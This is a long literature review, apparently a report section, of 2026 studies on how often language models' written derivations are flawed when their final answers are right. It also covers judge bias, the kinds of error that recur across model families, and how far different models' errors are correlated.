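Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, asked four models to find faulty steps in mathematical derivations from PRMBench, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. They compared each model's results on three groups of errors: redundant steps, invalid steps, and a group that includes missing conditions. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons and had a tiny effect in the twelfth. These results are indirect evidence on whether a judge that knows the correct answer is more likely to overlook errors in a derivation that reaches it.

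This is weak evidence against a bias. A judge that can solve the problem can work out the answer itself, so supplying it changes little. If being given the answer made a judge more lenient towards derivations that end correctly and stricter towards the rest, the two effects could also cancel out in the average. A better test would give judges derivations with the same faulty step, some ending in the right answer and some in a wrong one.

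Zheng and colleagues had the judges sort 200 derivations, and the results suggest how such a bias could arise. All 200 led to the right answer, but 100 lacked steps that the proof needed. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 13 of these incomplete derivations as sufficient. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mainly to its tendency to check whether the premises supported the conclusion instead of whether the written steps did. A judge that does this will pass almost any derivation with a correct ending. GPT-4o accepted 11 of the incomplete derivations, but it also rejected 20 of the 100 complete ones, so it was not especially lenient overall.

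People may have the same weakness. GRACE's annotators saw the correct answer highlighted beside each question, and the kappa scores can't reveal a bias that both annotators in a pair share.

There is even less evidence on whether judges favour derivations from their own model family. Such favouritism would matter for GRACE's training labels, because five of the ten models that wrote the derivations were Qwen models, and so were two of the three judges. If the Qwen judges overlooked the kinds of mistake that Qwen models make, they could outvote the Gemma judge. The test set avoids this problem because it uses human labels, but neither GRACE nor LSR-BEN reports separate results for judges on derivations from their own family.

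Pham and colleagues' training experiments offer weak evidence that a Qwen judge doesn't strongly favor derivations from Qwen models. They had a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge score the faithfulness of derivations from nine versions of Qwen3, which differed in size and training. The Qwen judge's scores averaged only about half a point higher out of 100. However, the two judges may differ in general strictness, which could hide a preference. To rule that out, both judges would also have to score derivations from a Gemma model.

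## How often do answers and derivations part, and does it depend on the model?

Published rates of mismatch between answers and derivations range from under 1% to more than 80%. Some of that spread comes from the models and the problems, but a good deal comes from what the studies count. Some studies report the share of flawed derivations that end in a right answer, while others report the share of right answers that have a flawed derivation. The definition of "flawed" also varies, from a proven error to a step that software failed to confirm.

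### The 49.5% figure and what it leaves open

In GRACE's test set, 49.5% of the derivations with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues report 47.3% for the logical questions, which come from examinations, and 51.6% for the questions about Wikipedia passages. These are percentages of flawed derivations, so they do not measure how many right answers rest on flawed reasoning.

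Two hypothetical models illustrate how much answers and derivations can differ in correctness. Each model writes 1,000 derivations, and half of its flawed derivations end in the right answer.

| | Flawed derivations | Right answers among them | Sound derivations | Right answers among them | Flawed share of all right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 50 | 900 | 850 | 50 of 900 (6%) |
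| Model B | 800 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 400 of 600 (67%) |

Model A's correct answers seldom come with flawed derivations, but model B's usually do.

Pham and colleagues don't report the flawed share of right answers, but their other results limit it. On the logical questions the models scored about 70%, which for multiple-choice questions should be close to plain accuracy. If f is the share of derivations with an unfaithful step, and every other derivation reached the right answer, accuracy would be 0.473f + (1 − f). Real accuracy can't be higher than that, so

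0.70 ≤ 0.473f + (1 − f), which gives f ≤ 0.57

At most 0.473 × 0.57 / 0.70, or about 38%, of the right answers can then have a flawed derivation. About 30% of the steps on these questions were unfaithful. If the derivations are similar in length, at least 30% of them must contain an unfaithful step, which means that roughly 20% or more of the right answers have a flawed derivation.

Neither 47.3% nor this range of 20% to 38% is an estimate for ordinary use. Pham and colleagues built the test set from derivations on which their three model judges disagreed, so derivations that all three approved were unlikely to be included. Ordinary derivations presumably contain fewer unfaithful steps. It is unknown whether the flawed ones also reach the right answer less often.

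### Counts that give both rates

The missing counts come from mathematics problems. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four small open models attempt school and competition problems up to eight times each. For each model, Theron kept only the problems it got right in 15% to 85% of its usable attempts, which left 3,873 derivations. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, then looked for the first wrong step in each derivation, with access to a reference solution.

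| Model | Derivations with a wrong step | Of these, right answers | Flawed share of all right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 34 (7%) | 34 of 709 (5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 | 120 (17%) | 120 of 733 (16%) |
| Mistral-7B | 761 | 72 (9%) | 72 of 508 (14%) |
| Phi-4 | 66 | 5 (8%) | 5 of 102 (5%) |

These rates are far below GRACE's, even though Theron also selected for difficulty. One likely reason is the form of the answer. An arithmetic slip nearly always changes the final number, and a model is unlikely to reach the right number by luck, whereas a random guess on a four-option question has a one in four chance of being right. The judge may also have missed some errors. In a preliminary test on ProcessBench, it approved 97 of 100 sound solutions and found the exact faulty step in 85 of 100 flawed ones. Having the right answer could also have made it more likely to approve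 flawed derivations that reached that answer.

The share of correct answers with flawed derivations also depends on problem difficulty, even for a single model. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (124 million parameters) on computer-generated word problems with up to 15 operations and used a program to check its derivations. On problems as long as those in its training data, correct answers and valid derivations almost always occurred together. On the hardest test problems, which had 23 operations, the model answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had an invalid derivation.

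More than half of these invalid derivations had correct grammar and arithmetic, and failed only because some step used the wrong quantities. In one problem, for example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine) and as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees, which is 21. To count a manatee's organs, a solver should add its glands to its ilea. A solver that adds the number of manatees in the marsh instead gets the same total, but the program rejects the step. The problem makes the two quantities equal, so its premises do entail that total. The 31.6% may therefore include some derivations that a logician would accept.

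### What an unverified step means

LogicTrack, which translates each step into formulas for the prover Z3, produces much higher rates than either of these studies. Hu and colleagues first ran seven models without feedback from the prover. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the share of problems with a right answer and every step verified ranged from 9% for Llama-3.1-8B to 26% for GPT-5-nano. Dividing by each model's accuracy shows that 17% to 38% of right answers had a fully verified derivation, while the other 62% to 83% had at least one step that Z3 did not confirm.

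The table gives accuracy and then the average share of unverified steps, in percent, for three of the benchmarks. The model that Hu and colleagues call "Gemini-2.5" is Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small and cheap member of that family.

| Model | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100 / 11 | 100 / 25 | 72 / 39 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 99 / 64 | 88 / 65 | 79 / 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 / 25 | 80 / 44 | 75 / 42 |
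| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 / 35 | 63 / 38 | 59 / 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 / 15 | 54 / 37 | 69 / 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 / 34 | 60 / 41 | 48 / 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 / 19 | 27 / 38 | 48 / 34 |

On PrOntoQA, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano answered almost every question correctly, but 64% of Gemini's steps went unverified, compared with 11% of GPT-5-nano's. Gemini's 99% accuracy doesn't show whether its reasoning was sound, since a model may find the answer without relying on the steps it writes. But other parts of the results suggest that bad logic is not the main reason so many of its steps went unverified.

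The share of Gemini's steps that went unverified hardly changes with the difficulty of the problem. It was 64% on PrOntoQA, where every step applies the same simple rule, and 63% on LogiQA's civil service questions, where Gemini's accuracy was only 62.5%. Faulty reasoning should be much rarer on the easier set, and GPT-5-nano's unverified share was indeed lower there, at 11% compared with 55% on LogiQA. Gemini's steady rate looks more like the result of a writing style that the translator, GPT-4o-mini, handles badly. GPT-4o-mini can evidently translate PrOntoQA's content, because it did so for most of GPT-5-nano's steps on the same problems. Mistral-7B's results are also hard to explain if unverified means illogical. It got a third of the PrOntoQA problems wrong, but Z3 confirmed 81% of its steps.

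The derivation about Sally that Hu and colleagues print shows how a harmless habit could produce such a rate. After proving in two steps that Sally is not bitter, the model adds a third step concluding that the hypothesis matches the derived fact and is therefore true. This step is about the argument rather than Sally, so it may have no sensible translation into the problem's formulas. If Z3 fails to confirm it, one-third of a sound proof goes unverified. Z3 will also fail to confirm a sound step if the model omits one of the step's premises.

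Most of Gemini's 64% therefore very likely reflects style and translation. GPT-5-nano's 11% may or may not have the same causes. Finding out would require reading a sample of the unverified steps by hand, which Hu and colleagues do not report doing.

### Stronger models and reasoning models

GRACE's human labels avoid the translation problem, and they show large differences between models. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest rate of unfaithful steps in the test set, at 16.1%. The three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters averaged 23.8%, and the five with 7 to 14 billion averaged 43.7%. Gemini-3-Flash had a rate of 30.8%, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 58.1%.

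With ten models and 2,044 steps, each figure rests on only about 200 steps, but a gap of 20 points is too large to be chance. Its cause is less clear. The three larger open models are also among the newest, so size may explain less of the gap than it appears to. The selection of derivations may also have affected the gap, because disagreements among judge models from the same two families, Qwen and Gemma, determined which derivations went into the test set. These judges may have disputed their own families' reasoning less often or in different places than Llama's.

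Zheng and colleagues compared model types with MATP, their prover-based checker. They tested five general models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama-3.1, and five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Both groups answered the simpler problems about equally well, but the reasoning models more consistently wrote derivations that contained a proof. On PrOntoQA-OOD, more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's derivations were in class T1, with a right answer, no incorrect step and a complete proof. Llama-3.1-8B often reached right answers without a proof. Llama-3.1-70B did better than the 8B model but worse than the reasoning models.

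The 96% needs qualifying because PrOntoQA-OOD is easy, MATP accepts derivations that skip steps, and every problem in the sample is labeled "true". The advantage also shrinks on harder problems. On ProofWriter, some reasoning models' derivations lacked a proof. On FOLIO, all ten models produced more derivations with incorrect steps, partly because MATP handles FOLIO's language poorly. On FLD's random proof trees, Zhou and colleagues required every step to follow from the premises it cites, and only 13% of DeepSeek-R1's derivations passed.

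It is also unclear which part of a reasoning model's output Zheng and colleagues graded. A reasoning model normally works through a long trace, full of false starts, and then writes a short explanation. They probably graded the explanation, since the derivations they print from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, have fewer than ten sentences after a filter removed tentative remarks and repetitions. If so, the reasoning models had already found the answer when they wrote the text that MATP graded, whereas a general model had to search for a proof and present it at the same time.

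Training on a reasoning model's output does not by itself produce sound derivations. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) asked models to prove statements from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical terms written in OWL, a formal language for classes and relations. One of the models was a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek had trained on derivations from DeepSeek-R1. Only 7% to 8% of its proofs were correct throughout, about the same as for Qwen2.5-32B without that training. The figure for OpenAI's o4-mini was 86% to 93%. The two Qwen-based models got 53% to 61% of individual steps right, so most of their proofs had several errors.

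Models that score similarly on final answers can differ greatly in how well they write proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write machine-checkable proofs in a small formal language. The table compares three models' scores on one of the simpler tasks, in propositional logic, with their scores on MATH-500, a benchmark that grades only final answers.

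| Model | Right answers on MATH-500 | Correct proofs in propositional logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The problems differ, so this doesn't measure how often right answers come with bad derivations. GPT-4.1 may also have lost marks because it handled an unfamiliar notation badly. But DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would look almost the same to a buyer who compared only their answers.

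Rankings of models by the soundness of their steps don't carry over from one measure to another either. GPT-4o-mini had the worst rate of the ten models in GRACE, but the lowest share of unverified steps of the seven models in LogicTrack, averaged over all eight benchmarks. This may be because GPT-4o-mini also did LogicTrack's translation, and a model may translate its own style most easily. The two tests also use different problems and criteria.

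### Correct steps, wrong answer

MATP's class F1, for wrong answers without a wrong step, includes GPT-4o's proof that Bob is white and the Llama derivation that got stuck on one line. In a third example, QwQ-32B wrote that Fiona is quiet, that quiet things are green and that Fiona must be green, but ended with "Therefore, Fiona is not green." MATP must have treated this last line as the answer, because it would contradict the premises if it were counted as a step.

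Only some of these derivations prove one answer and state another. Others stop before the proof is complete. Canoğlu and Qara had five models lay out their reasoning as a tree of steps for a prover to check. Together, the models gave 750 first answers to ProofWriter problems labeled true or false, and 81% were right. Nearly all the others were "uncertain", and only 0.1% of the 750 gave the opposite label. In one of the "uncertain" cases, Grok 4.3 had to decide whether Bob is green. It took one correct step and stopped because it found no connection between Bob and being green. The connection would have appeared three steps later.

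On ProverQA, a benchmark with longer proofs, the prover confirmed every step in 71% of the trees that ended in a mistaken "uncertain", nearly the same as the 75% for trees that ended in a correct answer. But the mistaken trees averaged 4.9 steps, compared with 8.7 for the correct ones. Most of these failures therefore look like unfinished searches whose steps are valid.

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, isolated cases in which the derivation reaches the right answer but the model then gives the wrong one. Their problems define a logical operator with a truth table, often under an invented name. For example, BLIF gives "true" only if its first input is true and its second is false. The model has to evaluate a chain such as (A BLIF B) BLIF C. If A and C are true and B is false, then (A BLIF B) is true, and "true BLIF true" is false. A problem's depth is the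 number of times the model has to apply an operator.

At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, each of its seven steps was correct and the last one was "true", but the model answered "false". When Rao and colleagues showed these derivations to Claude in a new conversation and asked for the value of the last step, it answered correctly every time. In chains that mixed different operators, 17 of its 19 errors were the same kind.

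Rao and colleagues attribute this to the way language models generate text one token at a time, but that would predict a much more general problem than they found. At depth 8 the same model made only five errors in 450 problems, and GPT-4o and o3-mini made almost none at any depth from 6 to 10. Llama-3.1-70B made many errors on the hardest operator, but its answers were only about two tokens long, so they contained no derivation to contradict. Claude's mistakes were not very stable. When Rao and colleagues reran the 31 problems at the setting that minimises randomness, 46% went wrong again.

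The instructions may have contributed, because the standard prompt told Claude to answer with only "True" or "False" and it wrote out its steps anyway. When the prompt instead asked for each look-up in turn and then a final answer, Claude made no errors in 300 problems, compared with 34 errors on the same kinds of problem under the standard prompt. A developer could also guard against this particular failure simply by calling the model a second time to read the answer off the last step.

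Theron's mathematics data suggest that the reverse case is uncommon elsewhere. In 32 of the 3,873 derivations, the answer was wrong but the judge found no wrong step, which is 0.8% of all derivations and about 2% of those with wrong answers. The rate was highest for Phi-4, at 7 of 170 derivations, or 4.1%. These figures may be too high, because the judge sometimes overlooks errors. In its preliminary test, it failed to place the error within one step in 6 of 100 flawed solutions, and a similar miss rate could account for all 32 cases. On the other hand, the judge may flag a sound step because the answer is wrong, which would hide some real cases.

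### Which models have had their steps graded?

Most of these results come from small or older models. The table lists the newest or strongest models whose steps each group graded.

| Study | Newest or strongest models graded |
|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5-nano, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini |
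| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Wu and colleagues | A preview of Gemini 3 Pro |
| Rao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Canoğlu and Qara | Grok 4.3 |
| Theron | Phi-4 |

Several stronger models only judged other models' steps, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro in GRACE and Claude Opus 5.5 in Theron's experiments. Claude models are especially scarce among those graded. GRACE, LogicTrack and MATP include none, and Rao and colleagues checked Claude Sonnet 4's steps only where its answer was wrong, so their check can't reveal right answers with bad derivations. None of the groups in the table graded GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026.

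The Gemini 3 Pro preview, which proved nearly all of LogicGraph's problems, is probably the best guide to how such models perform. But Wu and colleagues told it to cite its premises. A model explaining its answer to an ordinary user has no such instruction and may leave out steps it could easily have supplied.

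## Which errors recur, and do model families share them?

An error can be systematic in three senses, and each needs its own evidence. A model may repeat its error when asked the same question again. Models from different families may make the same kinds of error, such as reversing a conditional. Or they may fail on the same problems. If GPT and Claude models both reversed conditionals, but in different problems, each could catch most of the other's mistakes. If they failed on the same problems, their agreement on an answer would be weak evidence that it was correct.

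### Does a model repeat its own errors?

Self-consistency is a common method that samples several derivations for one problem and keeps the most frequent answer. It relies on wrong answers differing from one another. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, a vote over 25 samples will be wrong about 85% of the time, so extra sampling increases the error rate.

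Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, for example, three of the six possible pairs coincide, which gives 50%. The study used 74,944 samples on five benchmarks from models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. Switching reasoning on raised the chance of coincidence in all ten comparisons, which would happen about once in a thousand times if increases and decreases were equally likely. On problems with open-ended answers, reasoning also cut the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it.

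Reasoning may produce this pattern without creating new errors, by removing careless slips that vary from sample to sample and leaving misunderstandings that recur. Whatever the cause, ten identical answers from a reasoning model are much weaker evidence than ten independent answers.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that on many questions where the majority vote failed, every wrong sample gave the same answer. Some of this agreement is expected, because a majority vote can fail only if some wrong answer is common.

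On a true/false problem, any two wrong answers are the same, so the only useful test is whether the model gets the same problem wrong again. The best example is Claude Sonnet 4's occasional errors on long chains of logical operators, nearly half of which recurred when Rao and colleagues reran the problems. Errors that rare would seldom recur by chance, but the model didn't repeat them every time either.

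Models repeat many of their own errors. The evidence for this is good for final answers but weaker for steps, because two derivations can reach the same wrong answer through different mistakes.

### Four kinds of faulty step

Pham and colleagues let the error categories in GRACE emerge from the errors themselves. The model Qwen3.5-27B described in its own words what was wrong with each unfaithful step, software grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers merged the groups. About 11,000 faulty steps on examination questions ended up in four categories:

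- **Overreaching claim.** The passage states that "almost all" advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas, and the model concludes that every advance does.
- **Wrong argument reading.** The passage describes an alliance that fought Napoleon, and the model makes him a member of it.
- **Rule violation.** The passage rules out Canada for Berto, and the model sends him there.
- **Reversed reasoning.** The passage states that a group must be united to have political impact, and the model writes that an inability to unite is necessary for it.

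Llama-3.1-8B wrote the last of these, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the other three. The table shows how common each category was in the human-labelled test set and in two runs of the discovery process that used different models to describe the errors.

| Category | Test set | Described by Qwen3.5-27B | Described by Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching claim | 34.4% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Wrong argument reading | 34.4% | 21.2% | 29.1% |
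| Rule violation | 31.2% together with reversed reasoning | 28.0% | 21.1% |
| Reversed reasoning | See above | 26.4% | 16.7% |

The two most common error categories in the test set were the two rarest in the original discovery run. One likely reason is that the test set contains only derivations on which model judges disagreed, and judges can more easily disagree about whether a claim goes too far than about whether Berto may go to Canada. The 34.4% figures therefore probably overstate how often these two errors occur in ordinary derivations.

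The share of steps assigned to reversed reasoning also depends on the critic. It was 25.7% when Qwen described the steps and 13.3% when Gemma described the same ones. The categories overlap, since turning "if P then Q" into "if Q then P" also claims more than the premises support.

Pham and colleagues found the same four categories when they restarted the process with Gemma, and they take this as evidence that the categories don't just reflect how one model phrases things. But people merged the groups in both runs, and presumably they remembered the first list during the second. One group, false claims that the passage lacks some information, makes up 18.8% of the errors in Gemma's run and fits its category badly. The researchers put it under wrong argument reading, although they have a separate category for this mistake in questions about Wikipedia passages.

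The error categories appeared across all ten source models in the discovery run. In the test set, model size seems to matter more than family. Small Qwen and Llama models made more errors of all four logical kinds than the Qwen and Gemma models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The clearest anomalies were in individual models' answers to the Wikipedia questions. Ministral-14B overlooked evidence 20 times, unusually often for its size. Qwen3.5-27B made 25 unsupported claims, more than any other model except the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which made 30.

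These counts are too small to show whether families make the four logical errors in the same proportions. If about half the test set's steps come from examination questions, roughly 300 of those steps are unfaithful. Across ten models and four categories, that averages about eight errors per model in each category.

### Inventing a step to reach the goal

Wu and colleagues tested models from several families on LogicGraph, where the task is to find as many proofs of a statement as possible. They ran some of the models both with and without thinking.

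| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Valid share of all proofs offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.2% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Kimi-K2, thinking | 72.2% | 48.2% |
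| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 96.1% | 90.1% |

Model family doesn't predict these results well. Thinking tripled Qwen's success rate but added less than nine points to Claude's. Wu and colleagues list GPT-5.1 among the general models, so it probably ran with little or no reasoning. Its 21.6% therefore isn't a fair comparison with Gemini's 96.1%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 58.3%.

The models' errors were more alike than their success rates. Wu and colleagues separated errors in understanding the problem, such as overlooking a stated fact, from errors in inference. Most models rarely misunderstood the problem. Most of their errors were in inference, mainly drawing conclusions that didn't follow or that rested on only some of the required premises. For example, given "if A and B, then C" and only A, a model would conclude C.

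Wu and colleagues describe many of these errors as "result-oriented", meaning that a model that can't find a route to the goal invents an intermediate claim that would complete one. On one problem, Qwen3-235B with thinking turned off gave six proofs. Two were valid, and the others often depended on invented or unsupported steps. Saparov and He saw nearly the opposite in 2022, when InstructGPT took valid steps that led away from the goal.

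Some of the apparent inventions are only missing citations. In one example, QwQ-32B cited the two facts that a rule requires and stated the rule's true conclusion, but did not cite the rule itself, which was in the problem. The instructions may also have encouraged fabrication. They require a model to keep looking for proofs even after it has found the only one it can, and the model has information that the goal is provable.

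Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether giving a model the goal leads to invalid steps. In *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, they compared two ways of building a proof from science facts. In one, a small language model was given the goal and wrote the whole proof at once. In the other, a search program chose two statements at a time, and a language model that wasn't given the goal wrote what followed from them. Annotators judged 65% of the first system's steps valid and 82% of the second's.

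The second system had also trained on extra examples of single deductions, so hiding the goal wasn't the only difference between the two. Without those examples, it scored 74%. With 100 steps per system, the remaining nine-point gap could easily be chance. Hiding the goal may well help, but this experiment doesn't establish how much.

### Belief, memory and habit

According to three explanations for recurring errors, the model relies on something it learned in training instead of the contents of the prompt. The explanations differ on what it learned.

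Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Psychologists test for it with syllogisms, arguments of two premises and a conclusion, in which they vary validity and believability separately:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have wings. Swans are birds. So swans have wings. | All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. So whales can walk. |
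| Invalid | All birds have wings. Swans have wings. So swans are birds. | All birds have wings. Aeroplanes have wings. So aeroplanes are birds. |

A reasoner who attends only to logic accepts both arguments in the top row and rejects both in the bottom row. Evans, Barston and Pollard showed in 1983 that the column also sways people. Early work on language models found similar effects. Saparov and He found them with real and invented categories, and Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that content affects models' reasoning much as it affects people's. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 newer models with the syllogism design, using four prompt styles and three levels of randomness.

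Two studies from 2026 cover several models but test a related weakness, confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic task in which the player has to discover a hidden rule about triples of numbers. Suppose 2, 4, 6 fits the rule and the player suspects "even numbers going up by two". If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so the player has to try a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, to discover the mistake. Eleven models from several families tended to propose triples that fit the rule they suspected. Instructions to look for counterexamples raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%.

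*DERELAB* (2026) tests conclusions that new evidence can overturn, as when we conclude that a bird flies and then learn that it is a penguin. It reports statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. With around 10,000 judgments per model, however, even a tiny bias is statistically significant, and in one combination the gap between the conditions was only 0.008. More interestingly for derivations, models sometimes labelled the effect of new evidence correctly and then, in the same reply, gave a verdict on the conclusion that didn't fit the label.

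These studies make it plausible that prior belief distorts reasoning in many model families. But they test rule discovery and belief revision, which aren't deduction, so their findings can't replace results on syllogisms.

The second explanation is memory. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 well-known puzzles by hand to make 149 versions with different answers. In one familiar riddle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. In one altered version, the day is hot and rainy, and the solver must decide whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The intended answer is presumably that the dog is bald, so it has no fur to get wet.

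The strongest models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, so scores fell by similar amounts across the three families. The models often repeated the stock solution when it no longer fitted, which is good evidence of recall in those cases. The overall drop is harder to interpret because the altered puzzles may also be stranger than the originals. Testing the models on equally strange puzzles with no famous version would separate the two explanations. Many of the items are also riddles, whose answers can't be deduced from the text.

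Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also classified the steps of five small open models from the Llama, Qwen, InternLM, Mistral and Phi families, and found similar profiles. Between 46% and 51% of each model's steps were sound, and among faulty premises, insufficient evidence was the most common problem in every model, at 24% to 27%. Yet Qwen solved 74 of the altered puzzles and Mistral only 33, a difference one would expect to show up in the steps.

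The similarity between the models' error profiles may come partly from the classifier, because a classifier that often guesses will produce similar profiles for every model. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and its verdicts matched human ones only 71% of the time. It also labeled only ten derivations per model.

The third explanation is that models habitually use the usual meanings of words and symbols. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave models short logic questions, some of which redefine a familiar term. In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One question defines AB to mean A + B and asks for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under the new definition this becomes "A or B or not A or B", which is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro simplified the expression to B, which is right only under the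 usual definition, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the new one.

Claude failed on a different item, which described a NAND gate as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude pointed this out and used the standard definition, while ChatGPT accepted the new one. The scoring counts Claude's reply as an error, though it might have helped a user who had written the wrong definition by mistake.

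Thota and colleagues call reverting to a word's usual meaning the most prevalent failure across the three models, but the claim rests on four errors. On 30 questions, Claude and ChatGPT made three errors each and Gemini made six, and one-third of each model's errors were of this type. For Gemini, unstated assumptions were just as common. The examples show that this failure still occurs in recent models from three families, but they are too few to estimate how often. A better test would give the same definition to a familiar word and to an invented one, over many problems.

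### Was the model trying to reason?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that research describing base models' errors as biases or fallacies presumes that the models were aiming at valid conclusions. Developers train base models only to predict how text continues, so these models have no particular reason to give correct answers. A wrong answer can be an excellent prediction of what comes next, since textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of what went wrong.

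The paper shows how valid and invalid conclusions could come from one mechanism. Take two prompts:

- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,
- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

A model could complete both prompts by finding the name that appears only once and copying the words that followed it. This produces "Sam made dinner" for the first prompt, which is valid, and "Ann had lunch" for the second, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Earlier research had found circuits in language models that perform each of these steps.

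Chan and colleagues ran 7,600 prompts of each form through 13 base models from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo. Most of the models completed both forms with the predicted words most of the time. On this view, the models did the same thing in the valid and invalid cases, rather than reasoning well in the former and badly in the latter.

The argument is persuasive for base models, and it weakens some of the early evidence, such as a 2024 study of syllogisms by Eisape and colleagues that used only base models. But Chan and colleagues exempt models further trained to follow instructions, since that training selects for correct responses. The exemption explicitly includes models trained by reinforcement learning with correct answers as the reward. So the objection, as they state it, doesn't cover the reasoning models in GRACE, LogicGraph or Phantom Recall.

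A narrower version of it may still apply. Chan and colleagues' principle is that we should judge a model by what its training optimised. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero depended on the final answer and the format, so by that principle a wrong answer is a real failure, while an invalid step before a right answer is incidental. One can reply that people read the steps as reasons, and that a step offered as a reason is valid or invalid whatever produced it. That reply seems right for anyone deciding whether to rely on a derivation, but it is weaker for someone trying to infer the model's abilities from its steps.

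Chan and colleagues' experiment included no models with further training, so it doesn't measure how far such training removes the copying pattern.

Different model families make the same kinds of error, and this holds for models trained to answer correctly. Overreaching, misreading, breaking a stated rule and filling a gap with an unsupported claim all occur in several families. There is much less evidence that families make these errors in similar proportions or for the same reasons.

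### Do different families fail on the same problems?

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses published answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

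Models often agreed on their errors, and two models from the same company did so modestly more often, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

But random choice is a weak baseline. Question writers design some wrong options to be tempting, so people who fall for them would also agree more often than chance. The figure also doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question. Models that agree on wrong options don't necessarily fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because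 the models that were wrong tended to vote together.

Multiple-choice questions also hide shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong, but it did find such questions in open-ended mathematics and code, and in a set of science questions when the models had to write the answer instead of choosing it. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 67 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss is less than one in 100 million. Logic tests with two or three labels are therefore nearly useless for finding problems that every model fails, and tests that require a proof are much better.

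Errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and deduction problems have no equivalent.

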